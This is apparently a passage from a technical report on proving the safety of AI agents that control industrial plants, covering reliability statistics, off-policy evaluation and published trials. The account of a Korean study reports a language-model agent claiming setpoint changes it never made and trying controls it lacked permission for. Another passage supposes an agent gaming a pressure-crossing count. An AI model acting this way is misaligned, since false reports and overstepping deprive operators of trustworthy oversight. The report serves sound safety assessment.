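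A first year with no dangerous rises supports only the claim that the agent causes no more than three a year, which is 30 times the present rate. An agent that caused them at ten times the present rate would still have more than a one-in-three chance of causing none in its first year.

Good agents are also likely to fail the test. An agent that exactly met the budget would have only a 5% chance of getting through 240 years without a dangerous rise. To have an 80% chance, it would need to cause no more than one in about 1,100 years, a rate 13 times lower than the operator allows.

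### The case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argue that operating tests cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* includes industrial-plant control among the critical uses. It considers a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the system just meets that target, testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take 114 years.

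The column's requirement, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, is much less extreme and falls within the band that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Testing one column for long enough is impossible, but a company with hundreds of columns might accumulate enough hours if it can combine their records.

Repairing each fault as it appears does not remove the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability had fallen to 0.08% per input after six repairs. They extrapolated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that are harder to find. In their data from a command and control system, total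 testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

Faster testing is more promising for the column because its agent decides only every 15 minutes. If a computer could test one decision a second, 8.4 million decisions would take 97 days. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated tests can, in theory, support very high reliability claims for such slow systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the check that decides whether each output was right. For the column, the doubt would be about the plant model.

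Their 1993 paper also calculates what someone with no other information should expect after t₀ clean hours:

probability of another t clean hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one year without failures, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. Anyone who wants high confidence from a short trial must therefore start with good grounds for a strong belief in the system. Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on what other evidence exists, though people often cite their paper as if it set a fixed numerical limit.

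### Adding evidence from before the trial

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such earlier evidence with operating experience. The operator does not have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, only to state a confidence θ that the agent meets an engineering goal ε. The calculation then places all the remaining doubt where it does most damage. For a clean record, that is just above the rate p that the operator wants to rule out, since an agent only slightly worse than p is the hardest bad agent to detect. After t clean years,

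confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εt) ÷ [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If engineers are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

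The next table applies the formula to the column. The engineering goal is one dangerous rise in 800 years, and the operator wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 80 years.

| Confidence in the goal before the trial | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 460 |
| 50% | about 260 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 94% | 17 |
| 95% | 0 |

The trial contributes little in the lower rows. An operator who starts with 95% confidence needs no operating experience, so reviewers of the claim should look most closely at where that confidence came from.

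For conventional software, careful design and verification can provide grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with such grounds, n failure-free hours can justify expecting about 10n more. An operator can then expand in stages. About 14 months of testing on one unit gives 10,000 hours, enough to support 100,000 hours of early use across a few units, and experience from those units supports the next stage. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 also recommends probabilistic testing, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure, the kind of prediction an operator needs before each expansion.

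Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems containing AI may not qualify for this method. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good engineering practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, but does not establish a particular failure rate. That argument makes sense for an interlock with a few lines of logic, but not for a trained agent, which nobody expects to be free of bad responses. The operator would have better grounds for confidence in a simple gate and a trusted controller around the agent, an arrangement close to what Zhao and colleagues propose for cars.

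Under the conservative method, a failure during testing sharply increases the mileage required. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, one fatality occurs during testing. The ordinary calculation requires 243 million miles, while the conservative one requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the engineering goal has been met.

Both calculations also assume that each mile, hour or decision is independent of the others. The column's 35,040 decisions a year are not independent, because most resemble the one before. If the agent is dangerous only when the cooling water is warm, a clean trial from October to March provides almost no relevant evidence, even though it includes thousands of decisions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation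 between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that, without enough initial confidence, a long run of good results can eventually reduce confidence in a system. This can happen when a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

Some statisticians object to deliberate pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, because cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. For example, an operator might calculate an upper limit of 3 dangerous rises a year for an agent with one clean year and 1 a year for an agent with three, and conclude that the second agent is three times safer, when the only difference in the records is that it has run for longer. Zhao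 and colleagues also acknowledge that the worst-case assumptions for one question may be optimistic for another. A bound calculated to decide whether to continue a trial should therefore not be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Combining records from several plants

In one year, 240 similar columns could provide the 240 years of operation that the column's budget requires. Industry already pools failure data this way. *Empirical Bayes methodology for estimating equipment failure rates*, a paper on power stations, reports that many reliability databases combine records from different plants, and that ordinary estimates can be poor when equipment has failed rarely or never.

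The resulting limit applies to the average column, which may not resemble the one the operator cares about. If ten of the 240 columns have undersized condensers, those ten have contributed only ten years of evidence. Their own upper limit is 0.3 dangerous rises a year, which is 24 times the budget, even though the pooled record meets the budget. Oil & Gas Journal's *PIPELINE FAILURE RATES-1* likewise objects that merging failure statistics from unlike pipeline systems adds an error that the usual estimates omit, so analysts should first establish that the systems are similar enough.

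A compromise is to give each plant its own failure probability and use all the records to estimate how much these probabilities vary. Each plant's estimate then draws on data from the others without assuming that the plants are identical. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* explains software that does this. Sometimes the software cannot find a usable estimate of the variation and reports a distribution concentrated at a single value, as though all the plants were alike. If none of the 240 columns has had a dangerous rise, their records contain almost no information about how their risks differ.

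Engineers then have to argue from the equipment itself that the columns are alike in features such as condenser capacity, feed, sensors and valve speed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software products, and that the same program could be much more reliable at one site than another. Showing similarity is even harder with an agent because nobody can list in advance which differences will affect its choices. Starting at many sites at once would also spread any systematic mistake to all of them before anyone could detect it from the records.

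### When the agent or the plant changes

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on driverless cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence collected before it. A language-model agent can change when its supplier replaces the model, edits the instructions or connects a new tool. A hosting company can also change how the model runs, as Rosenthal found. Changing one sentence in the instructions might affect the agent's response in any condition, including some seen only once in years of records. The plant also changes as new feeds are introduced, condensers foul and valves are replaced.

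Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when there are good reasons to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case. For the column, suppose the operator began with 90% confidence and had just completed the 66 clean years that support the claim when the supplier updated the agent. Under their formula, the claim needs another 19 clean years if the operator is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, and about 175 if the operator is 80% sure.

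Despite the old version's good record, the new one needs more than 66 years of clean operation because the operator has only an 80% belief that it is no worse, whereas the old version also had the benefit of 90% confidence in its engineering goal. Under these assumptions, a supplier that updates its model every few months would never accumulate a useful record.

The same problem arises when the agent stays fixed but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated through a winter and now faces summer roads. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. This ratio depends on the assumed beliefs, so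 an operator would have to repeat the calculation for a column. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

Keeping the action gate unchanged may preserve more of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its AI evolves, if a simple safety subsystem handles most of the AI's failures. But they note that changing the AI also changes the failures that the subsystem must handle. A new version of the column's agent might make fewer mistakes but issue more harmful commands that the gate's limits allow. To detect this later, engineers need a record of which versions of the model, instructions and tools produced each decision.

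### What shadow running leaves out

Shadow running is a safe way to collect live evidence about a new agent. The agent receives the plant's data, but its commands go only to a log. A few weeks of this can show whether the agent reads the right measurements, responds in time and keeps its commands between 8 and 11 tonnes of steam an hour. It can also show how often the gate would refuse a command.

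The plant, however, responds only to its present controls. If the agent proposes raising the steam from 9.0 to 9.3 at noon and the staff leave it at 9.0, the next readings reflect the staff's choice. At 12:15 the agent may propose 9.3 again. The log then shows repeated proposals for slightly more steam, whereas an agent in control of the steam might have raised it to 9.3, then 9.6, then 9.9. Shadow running would probably miss the gradual drift that Rosenthal found.

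An operating log records only the results of what staff and the existing controls did, so it is direct evidence about the agent's choices only where the agent would have done the same. Even when agreement is high, the disagreements can matter. An agent that agrees with staff 99% of the time still differs from them for about 88 hours a year, and those could be the hours when a cooling system is failing.

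*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a safety monitor that can stop a car. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and their answer depends on the model they use.

Salako and Muhammad also find that when a log counts failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when trying to be cautious. At the column, an unnecessary cut in steam wastes product, while a missed cut can lead to overpressure. The log therefore has to record the readings, the proposal and the action staff took in enough detail to classify each mistake later.

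### Judging an agent from old records

Engineers can sometimes estimate how an agent would have performed from records of the old controls. The calculation, called off-policy evaluation, needs the two policies. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action under given conditions. The usual estimator, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the old controls did what the agent would probably have done:

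estimated upset rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ

Each of the n records covers one sequence of decisions, and yᵢ is 1 if an upset followed the sequence and 0 if not. An upset is a disturbance that needs attention but may be minor. To find the weight wᵢ, engineers divide the agent's probability of each recorded action by the old controls' probability of the same action, then multiply these ratios across the sequence.

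In the example below, each record contains only one decision, all made in similar conditions.

| Recorded action | Records | Upsets | Old controls' probability | Agent's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the steam | 200 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Hold the steam | 800 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The old controls had 18 upsets in 1,000 decisions, or 1.8%. The estimate for the agent is (10 × 3 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000, or 3.4%. It is higher because the agent would raise the steam more often, and raising it led to more upsets.

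The weights multiply across a sequence of decisions, so as sequences get longer, the estimate soon depends on a few unusual records. Ten increases in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while ten holds would have a weight of about 0.001. With these probabilities, each additional decision halves the effective number of records. After ten decisions, 1,000 records have an effective number of about one, and the column's agent makes 96 decisions a day.

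The method fails if the old controls never took the agent's preferred action. Conventional controllers are usually deterministic, so they always respond to the same readings in the same way. Suppose the old controller always held the steam in these conditions, and 1% of those decisions led to an upset. Every record would then have a weight of 0.4, and the agent's estimated upset rate would be 0.4%. Its true rate would still be 3.4%. The estimate is too low because the records contain no steam increases and so none of the upsets they cause, and for an agent that always raised the steam, it would be zero.

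An average weight of 0.4 instead of about 1 is a warning sign of a gap in the records. Engineers cannot fill this gap from the records themselves. They could use a plant model to predict the missing results, but they would then be relying on that model again.

Choices by control-room staff vary more, but the records may omit the reasons for them. If staff raise the steam only when they know that an easily separated feed is on its way, raising it will look safer than it would be for an agent without that knowledge. Engineers can avoid this bias by changing the setpoint by small random amounts and recording the probability of each choice. This gives good evidence about small changes, but none about the large ones that engineers were unwilling to try.

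### Changing only what the records support

Some methods for training an agent from old records limit how far it may depart from the baseline. In high-confidence policy improvement, engineers use one part of the records to develop a new policy and the other to calculate a lower confidence limit on its performance. They adopt the policy only if that limit is above the baseline's performance. For example, if the estimated steam saving is 4% but the lower limit is a 1% increase in steam use, the plant keeps its present controls.

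The second set of records has to stay unused until the final test. If engineers tried 20 useless policies on it, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

Baseline-constrained methods apply a similar rule to individual actions. For example, the agent might be allowed to choose a setpoint only if the records contain at least 100 uses of it in similar conditions, and otherwise have to copy the old controls. If the column has run at 9.5 tonnes of steam 400 times on mild days, the agent can learn whether that works well. If it has run at 10.5 tonnes only three times on hot afternoons, the agent does what the old controls would have done.

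This is a sensible way to save steam without entering unfamiliar conditions. It does much less for safety in emergencies, because they are too rare to learn from and the agent copies the old controls when they occur. The guarantee also normally applies to an average score, and if the records contain no ruptures, that score doesn't penalize a policy for making them more likely.

### Testing that the agent is no worse

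For more frequent events, the operator can compare the two regimes directly, using a non-inferiority margin fixed beforehand. Suppose the column has 12 upsets a year and the operator would accept an increase of up to 20%. The operator wants no more than a 5% chance of passing an agent that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the baseline. If upsets occur independently, the number needed under each regime is approximately

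2 × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ ln 1.2]² = 372

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. At 12 upsets a year, recording 372 upsets takes 31 years with the agent and another 31 with the present controls.

| Largest acceptable increase | Upsets needed under each regime | Years under each regime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,361 | 113 |
| 20% | 372 | 31 |
| 50% | 75 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 26 | 2.1 |

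A two-year trial can therefore show, with reasonable power, only that the agent has not doubled the number of upsets. Even if long records of the present controls gave the operator the exact baseline rate, the agent would still have to run for about 15 years under the 20% margin. Old records may also describe equipment that the plant has since replaced. Alternating the agent with the present controls from day to day makes the comparison fairer but does not reduce the number of upsets needed.

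An agent that is actually better can pass much sooner. If it reduces upsets by 30%, it has an 80% chance of passing the 20% test after about four years under each regime. Passing takes longer if upsets cluster. If they always came in pairs from the same disturbance, the operator would need roughly twice as many upsets.

### Counting near misses

One way to shorten these times is to count precursor events, which are milder, more common events that sometimes lead to the dangerous one. For example, if the column's pressure crosses 1.8 bar 200 times a year, a 20% test that counts those crossings takes less than two years under each regime.

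Counting precursors can mislead if the agent changes how often they become serious. Suppose that under the present controls there are 200 crossings a year and one in 2,000 becomes a dangerous rise, which gives 0.1 dangerous rises a year. The agent halves the number of crossings to 100, but one in 200 becomes dangerous. The agent would look twice as safe if judged by crossings alone, but it would cause five times as many dangerous rises. Checking the ratio directly would again take too long. To show that no more than one crossing in 2,000 becomes dangerous, the operator would need 6,000 crossings without a dangerous rise, which would take 60 years at the agent's rate of 100 a year.

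Intermediate pressures can give an earlier warning. The figures below are invented, but consistent with those two agents' rates of dangerous rises.

| Pressure reached | Times a year, present controls | Times a year, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 bar | 200 | 100 |
| 1.85 bar | 30 | 27 |
| 1.90 bar | 4.5 | 7 |
| 1.95 bar | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.00 bar | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Under the present controls, 15% of the crossings reach 1.85 bar, compared with 27% under the agent. A year of operation under each would probably reveal that difference, long before anyone could compare the numbers at 2.00 bar. To predict the last row from the earlier ones, engineers would need to show that the same physical process raises the pressure through every level. A sudden loss of cooling could send the pressure past every level within minutes, so engineers can learn little about that hazard from a good record of slow crossings.

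Before using a precursor as evidence, the operator therefore needs a physical explanation of how it leads to harm, and evidence that this explanation still holds when the agent is in control. The precursor's definition and the sensors also have to stay the same under both regimes. An agent rewarded in training for avoiding crossings of 1.8 bar may learn to hold the column at 1.79 bar, which lowers the count without making the column safer.

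Events that depend on people's judgement, such as a test driver taking over from a driverless car's software, are harder still to interpret. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google's car company, Waymo, which suggested that about one in five reported takeovers would have ended in a collision if the driver had not acted. The takeover rate can fall simply because drivers come to trust the car more, and some manufacturers leave takeovers they consider unnecessary out of their reports. Zhao and colleagues accept the trend in takeovers as a planning tool but reject it as a basis for safety claims. At the column, fewer interventions by control-room staff could mean that the agent has improved or that the staff have stopped checking it.

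## Trials and deployments on running plants

Companies have let AI control real cooling systems since at least 2018 and a chemical distillation column since 2022. These trials show how the plant responds to the agent's own commands, which simulators and old records cannot show. But most published results are about energy, steam or staff time, and few include a count of what went wrong.

### Language models at a Korean air-handling plant

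Joo and Kim, of the Korea Institute of Energy Research, published an unusually full record of language models changing setpoints on live equipment. They tested the agents first on recordings from the plant and then on the plant itself.

For the first part, the researchers built nine tasks from the plant's records and registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents them from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the results. Five tasks asked the agent to interpret a snapshot of the plant's display, and four asked it to diagnose a real incident. The researchers also scored whether the agent avoided each task's most plausible mistake. In one incident, for example, the drying unit stopped twice, which looks like a fault, but the unit's automatic logic caused both stops.

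The researchers used four models that a company can run on its own computers. When the models had only the raw addresses of the measurements, they avoided the main mistake in about 6% of trials. Adding names and units raised this to 60%, and adding a long description of the plant raised it to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the last gain is wide, from 3 to 38 percentage points, and the gain came mostly from tasks whose answers were in the description. For the two incidents whose lessons the description left out, the rate rose 13 points in one and fell 3 points in the other.

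In 80 diagnosis trials, the agents could search the plant's operating journal, which recorded past incidents, but they did so in only four. Lessons from the journal helped when the researchers put them directly into the model's instructions. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent with access to old incident reports will read them.

The second part consisted of 14 live runs. In eight, the agent had to make the very dry air leaving a test chamber slightly less dry. It succeeded every time, 15 to 21 minutes after its first accepted command. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. It succeeded in four, after about an hour. The two failed runs began with the chamber warmer than usual, and neither had enough time and commands to show whether the target could be reached.

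The action gate received 61 commands and refused 25 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Wrong setpoint: chilled water | 11 |
| Wrong setpoint: drying rotor | 3 |
| Wrong setpoint: fan | 1 |
| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

The design of the test explains many of these refusals. Joo and Kim told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to find out by trying. The 11 requests to change the chilled-water setpoint even followed the plant's own advice to adjust it together with the supply-air temperature. The refusals therefore show that an agent may try to use any control that seems relevant to its goal, whether or not it has permission, but they don't show that the 25 commands were dangerous.

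The agents' reports were a bigger problem. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. During one run, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. The equivalent at the distillation column would be an agent reporting that it had cut the steam from 10 tonnes an hour to 8 when the setpoint was still 10.

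Joo and Kim also counted the agent's factual claims that had no support in the information it had just received. Some of these claims may have been true.

| Model | Unsupported claims in a run |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), all runs | 24% to 68% |
| GLM-5.2, current readings added to every prompt | 31% to 38% |
| GLM-5.2, same setting without those readings | 47% to 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 4% to 19% |

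GPT-5.6 Sol took readings from the plant at every turn, which probably explains much of its advantage. It was also one of the two AI judges that scored the claims, but the other judge ranked the runs almost identically. With either model, the gate's log is a better record of what happened than the agent's account, and software can raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

The study reports no harm, but it covered only two tasks on one plant, and those tasks left little room for harm. Warming the supply air by 1 °C warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the gate limited the total change in supply air temperature to 3 °C, so the agent could warm the chamber by only about half a degree. The live runs also had no comparison with staff or a conventional controller. Even if all 14 runs had been alike, with a 19% chance of harm in each, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no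 harm.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Agents that do not use language models have a longer record. From 2016, Google used a system from its AI company DeepMind to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this saved around 40% of cooling energy. Staff said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

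The system chose new settings every five minutes, and Google used eight safeguards. Before each action, the AI discarded options in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against a list of limits from the data centre's staff, and the local control system checked them again. During operation, Google monitored the limits continuously and kept the AI in constant communication with the site. If the AI broke a limit, the plant switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules served as a backup, and staff could take over at any time.

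Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment could use, accepting smaller savings as a result. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than from other changes over the same period, such as better maintenance. It also includes no count of hand-backs or broken limits, so only Google's own statement supports the claim that the system ran safely.

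*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The survey does include DeepMind and Google's next project, with Trane, a supplier of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

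The comparison was much better this time. The agent and Trane's conventional controls ran on alternate days for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the two hours after each changeover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. The project team had tuned the conventional controls beforehand, so the baseline was stronger than in an average building.

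Luo and colleagues also compared how well the agent and the conventional controls kept to limits on quantities such as water temperature, which most such reports do not do. In the one experiment for which they show results, the agent met most limits about as often as the conventional controls did. They set no non-inferiority margin, so readers have to decide how close the results must be to count as "comparable".

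An operator could copy this design for the column, but would have to change it to measure harm. Discarding the first two hours after a changeover makes sense when measuring energy, but in a safety trial it could remove the excursions that an agent leaves behind when it hands over. Alternating days can also hide slow damage, because both controllers use the same equipment. If the agent wears out the steam valve, the present controls will perform worse too.

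Two other features of the trial would weaken a safety claim. The researchers retrained the agent every day, so the roughly 45 days it ran at each site cover dozens of versions. They also relaxed some limits during the trial after finding them too tight. This was reasonable, since the conventional controls had also broken some of those limits, but it changed what counted as a failure. For the column, engineers should continue to count violations of the original limits as well as any new ones.

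The agent also learned by experimenting. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it deliberately tried an action whose result was uncertain but looked promising. In a cooling system with cautious limits, a mistake does little harm. But the operator of a pressure vessel would want to know about any setting that allows such experiments before connecting the agent, and would probably turn it off.

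The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was running near its maximum and the agent had few options. The column is also most dangerous in those conditions, so most of the agent's good results would come in the hours that matter least for safety.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

A Japanese trial is closer to the steam example. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that a reinforcement learning agent had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in a row (Yokogawa, 2022). According to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, existing automatic methods could not handle the task, so staff typically had to judge conditions and move the valves by hand. Because the agent took over from human operators, a fair comparison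 would need the record of excursions under manual control.

The test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*. If no dangerous event occurred in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 31 such events a year. The test took place in midwinter, so it could not have shown how the agent behaves when warm cooling water weakens the condenser.

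Yokogawa (2023) reported that the agent went on to control the column for almost a year, after which the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. This is better evidence, but even a year without a dangerous event would lower the limit on the rate of such events only to about three a year. ENEOS Materials' decision to keep using the agent is a more meaningful endorsement than a supplier's praise, because the company could see how its own plant had performed. But it announced the decision jointly with the supplier, so the endorsement was not an outside check.

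Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that the company planned the test as part of a safety-technology project subsidized by Japan's economy ministry. The title also indicates that the companies now regard the agent as routine. Routine use adds operating hours that could support a statistical claim, provided that the companies publish the events along with the hours.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant used several agents with the same learning method. They control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from raw natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the amine. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers first built a detailed simulator and tested the agents against many disturbances. They then introduced the agents one subsection at a time.

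Starting with one subsection limits the damage from an early mistake and makes its cause easier to find. But it can't reveal problems that appear only when all the agents run together, such as one agent reducing the amine flow while another reduces the steam. An operator should therefore treat the first day with every agent connected as a new stage with its own tests. The article does not say what results the engineers required before each expansion.

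Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use. The effect on safety depends on where these savings came from. If the old controls used more amine than necessary because they responded clumsily, the agent may have saved some without reducing safety. If it simply ran the plant closer to the minimum amine needed, there is less time to respond before poisonous hydrogen sulphide passes into the treated gas. The 10–15% reduction is consistent with both explanations. Aramco's staff also report steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions, but the article gives no numbers for either.

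### What suppliers claimed in 2026

Honeywell's trial at a petrochemical complex run by Borouge in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, gave an agent more authority than most suppliers have claimed for theirs. Borouge completed a proof of concept on a live plant after trials in 2025. Ford (2026), writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, says the agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight".

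*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the trial results indicate the potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and 15% lower operating costs. These figures are forecasts of the maximum benefit. In June, Honeywell (2026) said the product behind the trial brings autonomous control rooms "into production", but in the same announcement it described Borouge as still working to demonstrate the potential of autonomous operations. None of these publications gives a baseline, the length of the trial, the number of abnormal situations or how often staff had to step in.

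Accounts differ even on a measure as simple as how early the software predicts an alarm. Honeywell reports that in several pilots its software predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. Ford reports up to 10 minutes of warning at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, while BIC Magazine reported an average of 12 minutes for what appears to be the same trial. The accounts may cover different periods or define the warning time differently, but an operator would need data on the underlying events, including the false predictions, to find out.

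Intel's claims concern the water, cooling and exhaust systems of its chip factories. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) reports 30% faster detection of anomalies in ultrapure water and 15–20% less work for technicians. Its summary reports a saving of more than 120,000 hours of labour a year, but the paper later gives the figure as "up to 120,000 hours". The further $7.5 million a year that Intel would save by preventing water-quality problems is an estimate, not a measured result.

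Intel's agents have less authority than the paper's title suggests. They diagnose problems and prepare work orders, and people must approve high-risk actions, including chemical and electrical ones. But the design lets agents change setpoints and valves, and Intel hopes to run its facilities without staff on site by 2030. The results so far come mainly from prediction and paperwork, so they would be weak evidence for unstaffed operation.

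Hitachi's agent suggests causes for equipment failures at a factory of the air-conditioning company Daikin, where a trial began in April 2025. Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026), in *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*, report that the agent's suggestions included the expert's answer 90% of the time, compared with 67% for a simpler AI system. This measure does not penalise wrong suggestions, so an agent that listed every part in the machine would score 100%. But a wrong suggestion here wastes some of a technician's time rather than rupturing a vessel. Yoshimura and Nonaka also name the lack of guaranteed real-time safety checks as a barrier to giving industrial agents more autonomy, an unusually direct admission from a supplier.

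Some of the most ambitious projects are not yet operating. In the trade magazine POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes Aker BP's Yggdrasil oil and gas development off Norway, where the companies hope to eventually start three platforms with one button. Production should begin in 2027, and Koch calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

### Savings compared with evidence on harm

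The first table shows how each group obtained its results.

| Trial | Who measured | Baseline | Duration | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Google and DeepMind | Past performance | Nine months | Direct control within narrow limits |
| Two buildings | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Tuned conventional controls on alternate days | Three months each | Up to 12 settings every five minutes |
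| Japanese column | Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Earlier manual operation | 35 days, then almost a year | Direct control |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Continuous control through the existing system |
| Korean air-handling plant | The researchers | None for the live runs | 14 short runs | One setpoint per run |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Borouge and Honeywell | Not stated | Not stated | Corrects abnormal situations, limits not stated |
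| Intel facilities | Intel | Traditional automation | Not stated | Mostly advice and work orders |
| Daikin factory | Hitachi, with expert raters | Simpler AI system | Trial began April 2025 | Diagnosis only |

The second table covers what an operator would need for a judgement about harm.

| Trial | Interventions by staff | Harmful events disclosed | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | No count | None | None reported |
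| Two buildings | Some hand-backs, no count | Broken limits, at a rate similar to the baseline | None, though the baseline's supplier took part |
| Japanese column | Not established | Not established; the companies call the test safe | Not established |
| Fadhili gas plant | "Substantial reduction", no count | None | None reported |
| Korean air-handling plant | None during the runs | No damage, but false reports in at least four runs | None of the live control |
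| Borouge, Ruwais | "Minimal" oversight, no count | None | None reported |
| Intel facilities | Approval of high-risk actions, no count | None | None reported |
| Daikin factory | Staff make the repairs | None | None reported |

Only the building trials here compare an agent with conventional controls on both energy savings and limit violations over the same period. They are good evidence that an agent can save energy while staying within ordinary limits about as well as conventional controls do. They provide almost no evidence about rare accidents, because neither controller would be likely to cause one in three months.

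Selective reporting can also exaggerate the savings, since companies are more likely to announce a good trial than a disappointing one. If ten plants tried an agent that made no difference, and their steam use varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of the ten would, on average, appear to save almost 8%. An operator should ask a supplier for the results from every site that tried the agent, including those that stopped using it.

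### Reported failures, and what silence can mean

The most useful failure reports come from researchers who published their difficulties along with their results. An early version of Luo and colleagues' agent ignored the effects of its own actions. The old controls had made the same choices so consistently that the agent could predict energy use well without learning what those choices did. The fault therefore did not show in its prediction score, and the team found it only by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect.

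At other times the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, so control went back to the conventional system. Sensors stuck, jumped or reported in the wrong units. Some data faults were noticed only after the building's system had taken over from the agent or someone had watched the agent closely. None of these problems caused reported damage, but all of them could occur at the column.

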